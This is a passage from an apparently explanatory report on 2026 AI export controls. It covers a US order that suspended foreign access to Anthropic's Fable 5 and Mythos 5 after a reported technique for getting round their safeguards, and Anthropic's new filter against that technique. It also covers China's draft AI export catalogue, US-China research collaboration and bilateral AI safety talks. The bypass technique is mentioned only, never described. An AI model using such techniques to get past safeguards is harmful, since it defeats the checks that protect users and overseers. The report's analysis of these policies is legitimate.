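Anthropic's foreign employees were among those who lost access. Law professor Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written three days after the order, that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It has not said how much foreign employees' loss of access slowed that work.

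On June 26, Commerce exempted a list of organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press reports that the exemption covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce's letter did not mention Fable 5. For four more days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

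Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested both models before their release. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as the only body outside the United States that had early access to the Mythos models. The order made no exception for the institute. A British minister told the Lords on June 16 that the models were unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether the institute's testing had stopped. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

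The order probably delayed access for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, rather than interrupting it, although The Next Web lists the agency among the organizations that lost access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 only that Anthropic was going to let ENISA in, and the agency did not begin testing until about three months later, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA and Anthropic also spent months negotiating the terms, which contributed to the delay.

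The order ended on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American organizations. Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to future models, faster reports of ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

In September, Anthropic reportedly let American organizations test Mythos 5.1 before release but excluded UK AISI for the first time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. A week earlier, however, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Nobody has confirmed the reason for Anthropic's decision, and the timing alone does not show that the June order caused it.

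### Was the order justified?

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the problem was. David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said the technique could make the model work as a cyberweapon. He said export controls were a last resort after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow weakness that exposed minor software flaws, and that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. But the government has not published contrary evidence, and if the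 tests are right, the order could not have kept those abilities from China.

A better defense of the order is that officials had to act before they knew how much the technique could unlock. Congress has not passed a law for pausing a dangerous model, and Just Security concludes that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be limited to private, one-off directives. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

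Critics argue that the order harmed the people it was supposed to protect. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, says the order hurt defenders of computer networks and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, adds that every AI model will have weaknesses that need patching. The harm to defenders is clear, since Mythos 5's main users were security teams, but it is harder to establish that Chinese developers gained from a shutdown of less than three weeks.

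Allied governments may react more slowly. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Most countries would find it harder to match a frontier model, because training one costs more every year. The paper therefore recommends negotiated guarantees of access and open-weight models as a backup, though many of the best open models come from China.

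### China's draft catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a license. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On October 16, 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 more entries, 23 of them for AI. Six of the AI entries would prohibit exports and 17 would restrict them, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

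A company cannot export a prohibited technology at all. To export a restricted one, it must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before serious negotiations and then an export license (National Law Review, 2026). The restrictions would cover a large model's weights, source code and other core technology if the model meets any of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026) checked which Chinese models met them in October.

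| Test | Chinese models that met it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | None: the largest totals were about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| A place in the global top ten on a public evaluation | Uncertain: the draft does not name a ranking |

The first test uses the same threshold as the abandoned American control on weights. The second matters more in practice, because Chinese developers save computing power by building very large models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so this model would need about 175 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations. It meets the size threshold however little training it gets. A developer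 could stay under that threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the American limits.

The third test is the vaguest. It can rank models by overall performance, narrower skills, worldwide use, training efficiency or safety, so a fairly weak model could need an export license because it is one of the ten safest in the world.

The training data can also trigger controls. If a developer trains a model on what China classifies as "core data" and offers it as a service, exporting the model would be prohibited. Exporting a model trained on less sensitive "important data" would be restricted. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developer also meets several safety conditions.

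### How publishing weights would work

If Moonshot trained a model with 4 trillion parameters on ordinary data, it would need a license under the draft to publish the weights. The draft excludes technology that is already public, but the National Law Review points out that this exclusion does not cover a first release. The ministry proposes to grant the license automatically, and according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, companies could go ahead once they had registered. Once the weights were public, a laboratory in Berlin could download them without a Chinese license.

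Different rules would apply to the same model if Moonshot kept the weights private. Foreign customers could use it through an app or over the internet without a license. But putting the weights on an American cloud company's servers in Virginia would count as an export, even if customers could only send the model questions. A license might be automatic if Moonshot owned the servers. Z.ai, which already offers models through Amazon, could therefore face more paperwork for the same service than a company that runs its models from China.

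The effect of the controls depends largely on whether "automatic" licenses really are automatic. The ministry has not yet published the licensing procedure or conditions, and officials could slow the process if relations with the United States worsened. ChinaTalk notes that the exclusion for public technology gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so its next generation would be well over the limit. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) focuses mainly on the uncertainty that businesses in India and elsewhere face about getting future Chinese models.

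One requirement has been in force since October 16. Companies must register exports of any technology in the draft, including exports they had started but not finished by then. They must register before they sell the technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of it. Registration is a filing and does not require official approval.

It is less clear whether a company must register before publishing weights. An open release comes with a license that lets people abroad use the model, which seems to match the second trigger. ChinaTalk adds that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing is using the registrations to collect information before deciding what to restrict.

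### Deepfake detectors and bug finders

Several entries cover tools that researchers use to make AI safer. The law firm Akin lists them in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Deepfake detectors with at least 98% accuracy and recall | Restricted |
| Deepfake detectors with at least 95% accuracy and recall, for protecting China's cross-border data | Prohibited |
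| AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Restricted |
| AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack sensitive systems, above set thresholds | Prohibited |
| High-performance methods for hiding information in images and video | Restricted |
| AI agents that plan tasks, use tools or work together, above set thresholds | Restricted |

Recall is the share of fakes that a detector catches. In a test with 1,000 fake and 1,000 real videos, a detector at the 98% limit catches at least 980 of the fakes and makes at most 40 mistakes overall. A weaker detector needs no license unless it belongs to the prohibited group, so the draft would restrict the most useful tools for spotting fakes.

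One reason to keep a good detector secret is that someone with a copy can test fake videos against it and keep changing them until one passes. But if it is kept secret, newsrooms and election officials abroad would have to manage without it, or use it as an online service if the ministry allows that (its explanation mentions online access only for large models). Tools for finding software flaws involve the same choice, because a company can use them to repair its programs and an attacker can use them to break in. The US government was worried about the ability to find software flaws too when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

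Researchers could still publish a paper on a restricted detector, since the draft exempts technology that academic publication has already made public. But it is unclear whether the exemption covers a first publication, as with a first release of weights, and the proposed automatic licenses do not cover prohibited technologies. A Chinese laboratory that works on protecting cross-border data might decide not to share its detector.

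### After the comment deadline

Public comments closed on November 15, 2026, and the ministries did not adopt the catalogue immediately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal described it as a draft on November 17, and Akin wrote on November 20 that the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were both unsettled. The registration duty continues until a final version takes effect.

The Commerce Ministry says the controls, which it calls "precise and limited", will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It is particularly concerned that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI to attack infrastructure. Ryan Etzcorn, of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, sees the controls as a signal to the West in industries where China has a growing advantage. ChinaTalk notes that recent additions to the catalogue have mostly been technologies that give China leverage, such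 as rare-earth processing.

The security argument is convincing for programs that write malicious code, which the draft would ban from export. It is weaker for large models, because a malicious group could still use a Chinese model online or download it after an automatically licensed release. The entries for large models would do more to help Beijing track what its companies send abroad, and give it a way to stop them later, than to keep the models from such groups. The draft also moves China toward a kind of control that it condemned in January 2025, when the United States issued its rule on model weights.

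### What counts as exporting a model

Officials can usually tell when a chip is exported and who receives it, but a government might mean any of three things by exporting a model. Rozenshtein lists them as transferring the weights, releasing dangerous information that the model produces, and letting a foreigner use the model at all.

| Action | US weights rule (never enforced) | US letter of June 2026 | China's draft, for restricted models |
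|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | License, with exceptions for allies | License | License |
| Letting a foreigner use the model online | No license | License | No license |
| Publishing the weights | No license | Probably a license | Automatic license for the first release |

Controls on model weights are the easiest to define, but they do not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of the developer's model without obtaining the weights.

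Controlling access would address that problem, but American law may not allow it. BIS's earlier advice that remote access is not an export applied to software as well as rented computing power, and it was still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the authority to control remote access.

The middle option, controlling dangerous answers, would be the most precise. A model could discuss a French poem with anyone, but giving a foreigner a working attack program would require a license. This option requires filters that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and Anthropic says perfect filters do not seem possible today. Its new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one.

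Publication is the hardest to control because it cannot be reversed. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. It now seems to accept that it cannot control open-weight models or that they are worth encouraging. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the voluntary system for reviewing new American models, completed in August 2026, excludes open-weight models. The review therefore covers only models that a company can still withdraw, as Anthropic did.

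The two governments' controls also cover different people. The American letter followed the logic of deemed exports and applied to foreigners wherever they were, so a British safety tester and Anthropic's own foreign engineers needed the same permission as a Chinese intelligence officer. China's registration rules apply when technology goes to a person or organization outside the country. Sharing a model with a German researcher employed in Shanghai does not appear to trigger them, but licensing it to a laboratory in Munich would.

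## Joint research by American and Chinese scientists

The share of Chinese research papers with an American co-author has been falling since 2017, so the chip controls of October 2022 did not start the decline. Investigations and prosecutions of American scientists came before the controls, and studies show that scientists with Chinese partners lost funding and influence after those investigations. Export controls do not cover most research that scientists intend to publish. But American funding agencies have begun using the export blacklists to decide which Chinese partners a grant can support, and universities sometimes end partnerships that no rule forbids.

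### Falling shares and rising numbers

In 2018, 26.6% of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author, the highest share so far, according to an analysis of the InCites publication database reported by Scientific American. By 2023 the share had fallen about 7 percentage points, to roughly 19%. Most of the decline came from papers with American co-authors, whose share fell 6.4 points from its 2017 peak, a larger drop than for any other country.

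Newer figures cover all of China's foreign partners together. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) counted 604,000 Chinese papers in the Scopus database for 2018 and 1.31 million for 2025. Papers with only Chinese authors grew from 464,000 to 1.08 million. Subtracting these leaves about 140,000 papers with foreign co-authors in 2018 and 230,000 in 2025. The number of papers with foreign co-authors therefore rose by almost two-thirds, while their share of all Chinese papers fell from 23% to 18%. Much of the fall in share comes from the faster growth of papers with only Chinese authors, and does not show that scientists ended their partnerships.

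The American figures look more like a real loss. Clarivate, which owns the InCites database, reports that US co-authorship with mainland China has been falling since 2019. US co-authorship with most other countries also dropped sharply between 2021 and 2022, so part of the later decline had causes unrelated to China.

Wagner found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell less in sensitive fields than in others. It fell by 3–6 percentage points in computer science, physics, engineering and similar fields, and by 8–24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. The reverse would be expected if security rules were driving scientists apart. She concludes that scientists kept their most valuable partnerships and let weaker ones go. Her data cannot fully support this conclusion, because they count co-authors from every country. The share would stay the same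 if a Chinese computer scientist replaced an American partner with a German one.

Wagner also suggests that researchers changed their wording to attract less attention. In a sample of computer science papers with Chinese authors, the word "jamming" became half as common after 2018, while its use worldwide rose almost fivefold. But "drone" became seven times as common in the Chinese papers, and sensitive terms overall increased more there than in the rest of the field. The sample also included papers with no American co-authors, and the researchers who wrote those had less reason to worry about American officials.

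### AI papers and AI researchers

The number of AI papers co-written by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, according to Stanford figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The 2026 study finds that the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors fell from 2020 to 2024 and links the fall to fewer joint papers by the two countries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers published through 2025. They conclude that international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021 and describe the years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation".

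Joint AI research by American and Chinese scientists was growing more slowly than expected long before the chip controls existed. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) found this pattern from 2000 to 2021. It compared the number of collaborations between countries with the number that random matching would produce, given how much each country collaborates overall. Suppose random matching predicts 160 Chinese-American papers one year and 250 a few years later, while the real number rises from 150 to 200. The two countries would be working together more, but the shortfall would have grown from 10 papers to 50.

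Rivalry may not be the main reason for the shortfall either. In the same data, most of the largest producers of AI research were drifting apart, including Germany, France and Italy, which do not restrict each other's scientists. Large research communities may need each other less and have more to offer smaller neighbors.

Migration has long connected the two countries' AI researchers. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* followed more than 350,000 AI scientists. Most of those who moved to China or the United States came from the other country. They often continued to work with colleagues in the country they had left, so refusing a student's visa may also prevent joint papers years later.

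KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, reports on a more recent survey of 1,304 scientists of all kinds, all of Chinese descent and already at American universities. Many had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. Many more people consider moving than actually move, so the survey is better evidence of fear among these scientists than of how many have left.

### What the causal studies found

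In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began investigating grant holders over undisclosed foreign ties, mostly with China. *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American scientists who had Chinese co-authors with those who had other foreign co-authors, in a sample of more than 113,000 scientists. After the investigations began, those with Chinese co-authors became less productive relative to the others. KTVZ reports a 10% decline in their impact, measured by citations.

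This comparison controls for anything that affected all international research equally, such as the loss of travel in 2020, but not for everything that affected work with China in particular. In interviews summarized in Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, scientists said they were reluctant to start or continue Chinese projects and had lost access to talented people and laboratories. The investigations could have caused this reluctance, but so could the criminal cases that began in the same year.

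Those cases belonged to the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) studied its effect on researchers in China. After it began, Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans published papers of lower average quality, with weaker co-authors. The program probably reduced China's access to good research partners, but the NIH investigations started too close to it for timing alone to separate their effects.

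*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues from 2009 to 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. After 2019, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others.

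Li and colleagues counted grants awarded, not applications, so their result does not show whether agencies rejected these scientists more often or the scientists stopped applying. Many of the scientists also changed research subjects. Changing subjects protected funding in less sensitive fields, but not in fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, and not for scientists of Asian descent.

By the end of 2021, 8% of the scientists with Chinese ties had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others, a difference of about 200 people in the matched group. People of Asian descent made up 56% of the scientists with Chinese ties and 64% of those in that group who stopped publishing. The count would not include anyone who moved to a Chinese university and continued to publish there.

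### How much export controls explain

None of these studies isolates the effect of export controls. Several other changes happened within a few years, and most of them affected scientists more directly than the chip rules did.

| Change | Date | Main effect on joint research |
|---|---|---|
| NIH investigations | From 2018 | Scientists risked losing grants over undisclosed ties |
| China Initiative | November 2018 to February 2022 | Scientists risked prosecution |
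| Pandemic border closures | 2020 to January 2023 in China | Visits and exchanges almost stopped |
| NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum on research security | January 2021 | Universities with federal money had to disclose more and set up security programs |
| China's Data Security Law | September 2021 | Sending "important data" abroad required a security review |
| US chip controls | October 2022 | Chinese laboratories lost legal access to the best chips |
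| NIH data ban | April 2025 | Researchers in China lost access to controlled medical databases |

Visa policy also affects joint research. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025) finds that scientists wrote more papers with Chinese colleagues after China granted their countries visa-free entry. The increase was clear for countries with weaker research systems but not for those with stronger ones, so easier travel to China might add little to joint research with Americans. American visas for Chinese students probably matter more, since many joint papers start in a shared laboratory.

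*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) comes closest to measuring the effect of technology restrictions. It compares patent applications in restricted and unrestricted fields and finds that American applications in China fell by 12–40% in the restricted fields. But companies patent where they expect to sell, so an American chipmaker that can no longer sell a product in China has less reason to patent it there, even if its engineers still talk to Chinese colleagues.

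The Entity List offers a more direct test. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, studied seven universities with close ties to China's defense industry, all of which were on the list by the end of 2020. The universities' joint papers with Americans increased from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while their papers with partners in other countries kept growing.

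Two of the seven universities, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, had been on the list since 2001, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, and American scientists wrote more and more papers with them for over a decade after that. So although the timing of the later fall seems to implicate the list, visa refusals or fear of prosecution may explain it better. Lu and Xiao have not yet estimated a causal effect, and a good first step would be to compare the two older listings with the five newer ones. The list probably mattered if the five lost many more American co-authors after 2020 than the other two did, and probably was not the cause if all seven lost them at the same rate.

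Export controls therefore explain little of how the decline began. They may explain more of what has happened since 2022, especially in research that needs advanced chips, but no published study separates their effect from those of other causes.

### A joint paper with Beihang University

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university and a colleague at Beihang want to make image-recognition systems more reliable in fog. They have no federal grant, no sponsor has asked for secrecy, and they plan to publish everything. The fundamental research exclusion covers their results, and according to Mondaq, it generally allows such work even with citizens of countries of concern. But Beihang is on the Entity List, which matters as soon as they exchange anything the exclusion does not cover.

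| What the American scientist wants to do | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Discuss ideas and results on a video call | No, if the results are for publication |
| Exchange drafts, and code that they will release with the paper | No |
| Send a camera or an ordinary laptop to Beihang | Yes, for most US-origin goods |
| Share code that her university plans to sell | Yes |
| Share a chip supplier's confidential design documents | Yes, and perhaps also to show them to a Chinese student in her own laboratory |

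A file can move from one row to another. If her university decides halfway through the project to keep part of the code for a start-up, she needs a license before sending that part to Beijing. She also needs a license for the laptop because Beihang is on the Entity List, even though her colleague could buy a similar model in a Beijing shop.

### When a federal grant pays

Funding rules are now stricter than export law. The Pentagon keeps a blacklist of foreign research institutions, the Section 1286 list. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* reports that the Pentagon has been barred since fiscal year 2026 from funding fundamental research that involves a listed institution. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities. The list now has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese, according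 to CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research outside medicine, plans to go further. Its letter of July 8, 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced that NSF grants would no longer pay for work with institutions on several government blacklists, including the Entity List and the Section 1286 list, or with those institutions' employees. Lead researchers on an NSF grant would also have to give up any position at a listed institution and any research money from it. NSF intends to introduce the ban in the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026, but the letter gives no exact date.

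The University of California, San Francisco warns its staff that the government created these lists under different laws and for different purposes, but research funders can use any of them to add restrictions. Under NSF's plan, the scientist in the example could still write her paper with Beihang but could not use an NSF grant to pay her graduate student to work on it.

In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed a broader restriction that would not depend on lists. It would bar the use of federal grants for research with China and other "countries of concern", according to Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported nearly 300,000 public comments on the wider package of grant rules. In China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of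 research decoupling* (2026), academics said the result could be a "near-complete decoupling". The ban would cover work with Omar Yaghi, a Nobel-winning chemist recruited by Tsinghua University, as 陳 notes in *10月上路！美媒：NSF新規上路 美國幾乎全面禁止與中國科學家合作*.

Congress is considering similar limits. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* would ban using any federal research award to work with an institution on a government blacklist. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the House version in May 2026. Another bill, the DETERRENT Act, concerns disclosure of foreign gifts and contracts. EdexLive's *US flags $900 million in university funding from countries of concern* reports that the Education and State Departments urged Congress in November to pass it, after universities reported receiving about $900 million in a year from those countries.

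The American and Chinese governments signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and renewed it for five years in December 2024. They limited the renewed agreement to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, so it gives no official support to joint projects in AI or quantum computing. It also does not override export license requirements or funding bans.

### Why universities refuse lawful projects

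A university risks much more by approving a project by mistake than the one paper it would lose by refusing. Under NSF's plan, universities must certify with each proposal that they comply. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns that a false certification could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus penalties. On a $500,000 grant, that could come to $1.5 million before penalties.

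The rules are also vague. Officials have not settled whether "collaboration" includes writing a paper together or talking at a conference. 陳 reports that NIH already treats co-authorship as a warning sign. According to ifeng, which cites the journal Science, NIH has told some grant holders that they need approval for any paper with an author at a foreign institution, even if all the research took place in the United States. A lawyer advising hundreds of professors may find it simpler to tell them all to avoid listed universities.

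Some universities are acting before they have to. The University of Kentucky told researchers to have their NSF collaborations screened, although the ban was not yet in force. The Pentagon has also encouraged caution. It audited 30 universities in 2026 and reported more than 80 steps to end foreign relationships, some of them "precautionary" and involving institutions not on its list. Its announcement, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, praised seven universities for going "above and beyond".

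Pressure from Congress has closed joint American-Chinese institutes, though no export rule required them to close. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that a House committee investigated nine of these institutes and that eight closed after attracting its attention. One was a graduate school in Shenzhen run by Tsinghua and the University of California, Berkeley.

### The NeurIPS dispute

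In March 2026, similar caution nearly split NeurIPS, a leading AI conference run by a California foundation. NeurIPS announced that it could not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. The conference's handbook linked to a government search tool that also covered the Entity List, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. The rule would have excluded Beihang University and companies such as Huawei.

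*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reports that Chinese organizations reacted within four days. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) also reports that several senior Chinese researchers resigned from their roles at the conference.

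NeurIPS (2026) backed down and apologized, blaming a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, who had linked to a much broader set of restrictions than the law required. The corrected rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, bars papers only from people and organizations on the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals, and from their representatives and affiliates. American law prohibits services to anyone on that list, and peer review counts as a service. The Entity List restricts goods, software and technology, so a team from Beihang, which is on the Entity List, can submit a paper.

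China had unusual leverage in this dispute. In 2025 it overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A boycott would have deprived the conference of many of its best papers. A smaller country whose universities were excluded by mistake might have waited much longer for a correction.

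### Security and the value of working together

Supporters of tighter rules argue that China's civilian universities work closely with its military, so an American scientist cannot know where shared knowledge will end up. Timothy Heath, a former China analyst for the US military, told the sanctions-risk research company Kharon that this cooperation is deepening. Fudan, for example, signed a cooperation agreement in July 2025 with a chip company that BIS put on the Entity List two months later.

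The argument for restricting joint research is stronger when public money supports the work. In February 2026 two congressional chairmen drew attention to a Stanford professor who had published about 58 papers acknowledging support from the US Energy Department. According to Mondaq, 31 of them were written with a research center belonging to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. Both the center and the academy are on the Entity List. Export rules exclude published research, so the joint papers may well have been lawful under those rules, which is why Moolenaar and others also want funding bans.

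Universities may also be easy targets. Walker-Munro (2025), in *Moving beyond “dual use”*, argues that most quantum research takes place in universities, which rarely prioritize security. He does not think longer lists of sensitive technologies would solve this, because every branch of quantum research has possible military or intelligence uses.

Scientists reply that the restrictions damage American research too. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist, said NSF's plan would do American science no good at all. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* notes that China's share of the world's scientific papers is now almost twice that of the United States, so cutting ties would make it harder for Americans to follow the best work. Philip Altbach, a scholar of higher education, said in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*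 that losing these ties harms both countries, especially the United States while its research funding is falling.

Citation figures partly support the scientists. Wagner finds that Chinese papers with foreign co-authors received 72–86% more citations than the world average for their field from 2018 to 2022, while papers with only Chinese authors reached the average around 2024. The best scientists find foreign partners most easily, which must explain part of the difference. The AI migration study matched similar scientists to reduce this effect and still found that the two countries' joint papers had more impact.

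Much of the disagreement is about what a partner learns that readers of the paper do not. Anyone in Beijing can download a published article, whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it, but a co-author also learns which approaches failed, how to run the equipment and what the American laboratory plans to do next. This is a good reason to restrict secret jobs and access to confidential data and sensitive equipment, but a weaker reason to ban joint papers on subjects such as dentistry, where the partner learns little of military value.

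## AI safety talks between Washington and Beijing

Export controls have not stopped the American and Chinese governments from discussing AI safety, but the talks have settled few details. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented AI chips. By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working. Scientists from the two countries have cooperated unofficially for longer. Some kinds of safety research reveal little that a rival could use.

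### Geneva and nuclear weapons

AI was first on the agenda of a US-China presidential meeting in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. In May 2024, officials from both governments met in Geneva for talks devoted to AI. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), the governments planned further rounds. The next official dialogue took place 28 months after the Geneva talks, under a different American president.

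In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. The White House's summary was narrower, mentioning only human control over the decision and a general need for prudence with military AI. Using AI to warn a president of incoming missiles would fit that wording, as long as the president made the final decision.

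### The September agreement

The Trump administration held no official AI dialogue with China for its first 20 months. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start one (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear that China was gaining an advantage in AI, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026).

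Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Later that week, he said the United States had also taken all national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) adds that China's list of eight results from the Washington summit did not mention the controls either.

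One of those results was the AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The two announcements are otherwise almost identical. Both sides promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents.

Neither government was offering to slow AI development. China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls from American technology leaders to do so as "fear-mongering". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

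### The Shenzhen summit

The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips on Monday, November 16. China's Commerce Ministry protested the next day and threatened countermeasures. Trump landed in Shenzhen on Wednesday, and the rule took effect on Thursday, the day he and Xi held talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting.

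According to that account, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. On November 20 Bessent went further and told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

If both governments mean it, the understanding covers much more than the one on nuclear weapons in 2024. But as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out, nobody has explained how much human involvement is enough. A commander who sends 50 armed drones to attack a column of vehicles could approve the mission once and let software choose the targets, or confirm each strike. A human is involved either way, but only the second method lets someone stop the software from hitting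 an ambulance.

Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what the guardrails would require or when the two sides would negotiate them. A day earlier he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he wants a deal with China alone, but they make a broader treaty unlikely.

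On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines between the West and China, along with shared incident reporting and testing. She warned of "unprecedented danger" from increasingly autonomous AI tools (Wickham, *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*). Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* notes that Washington and Beijing had still not announced whether their own channel was in operation.

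### What the incident channel lacks

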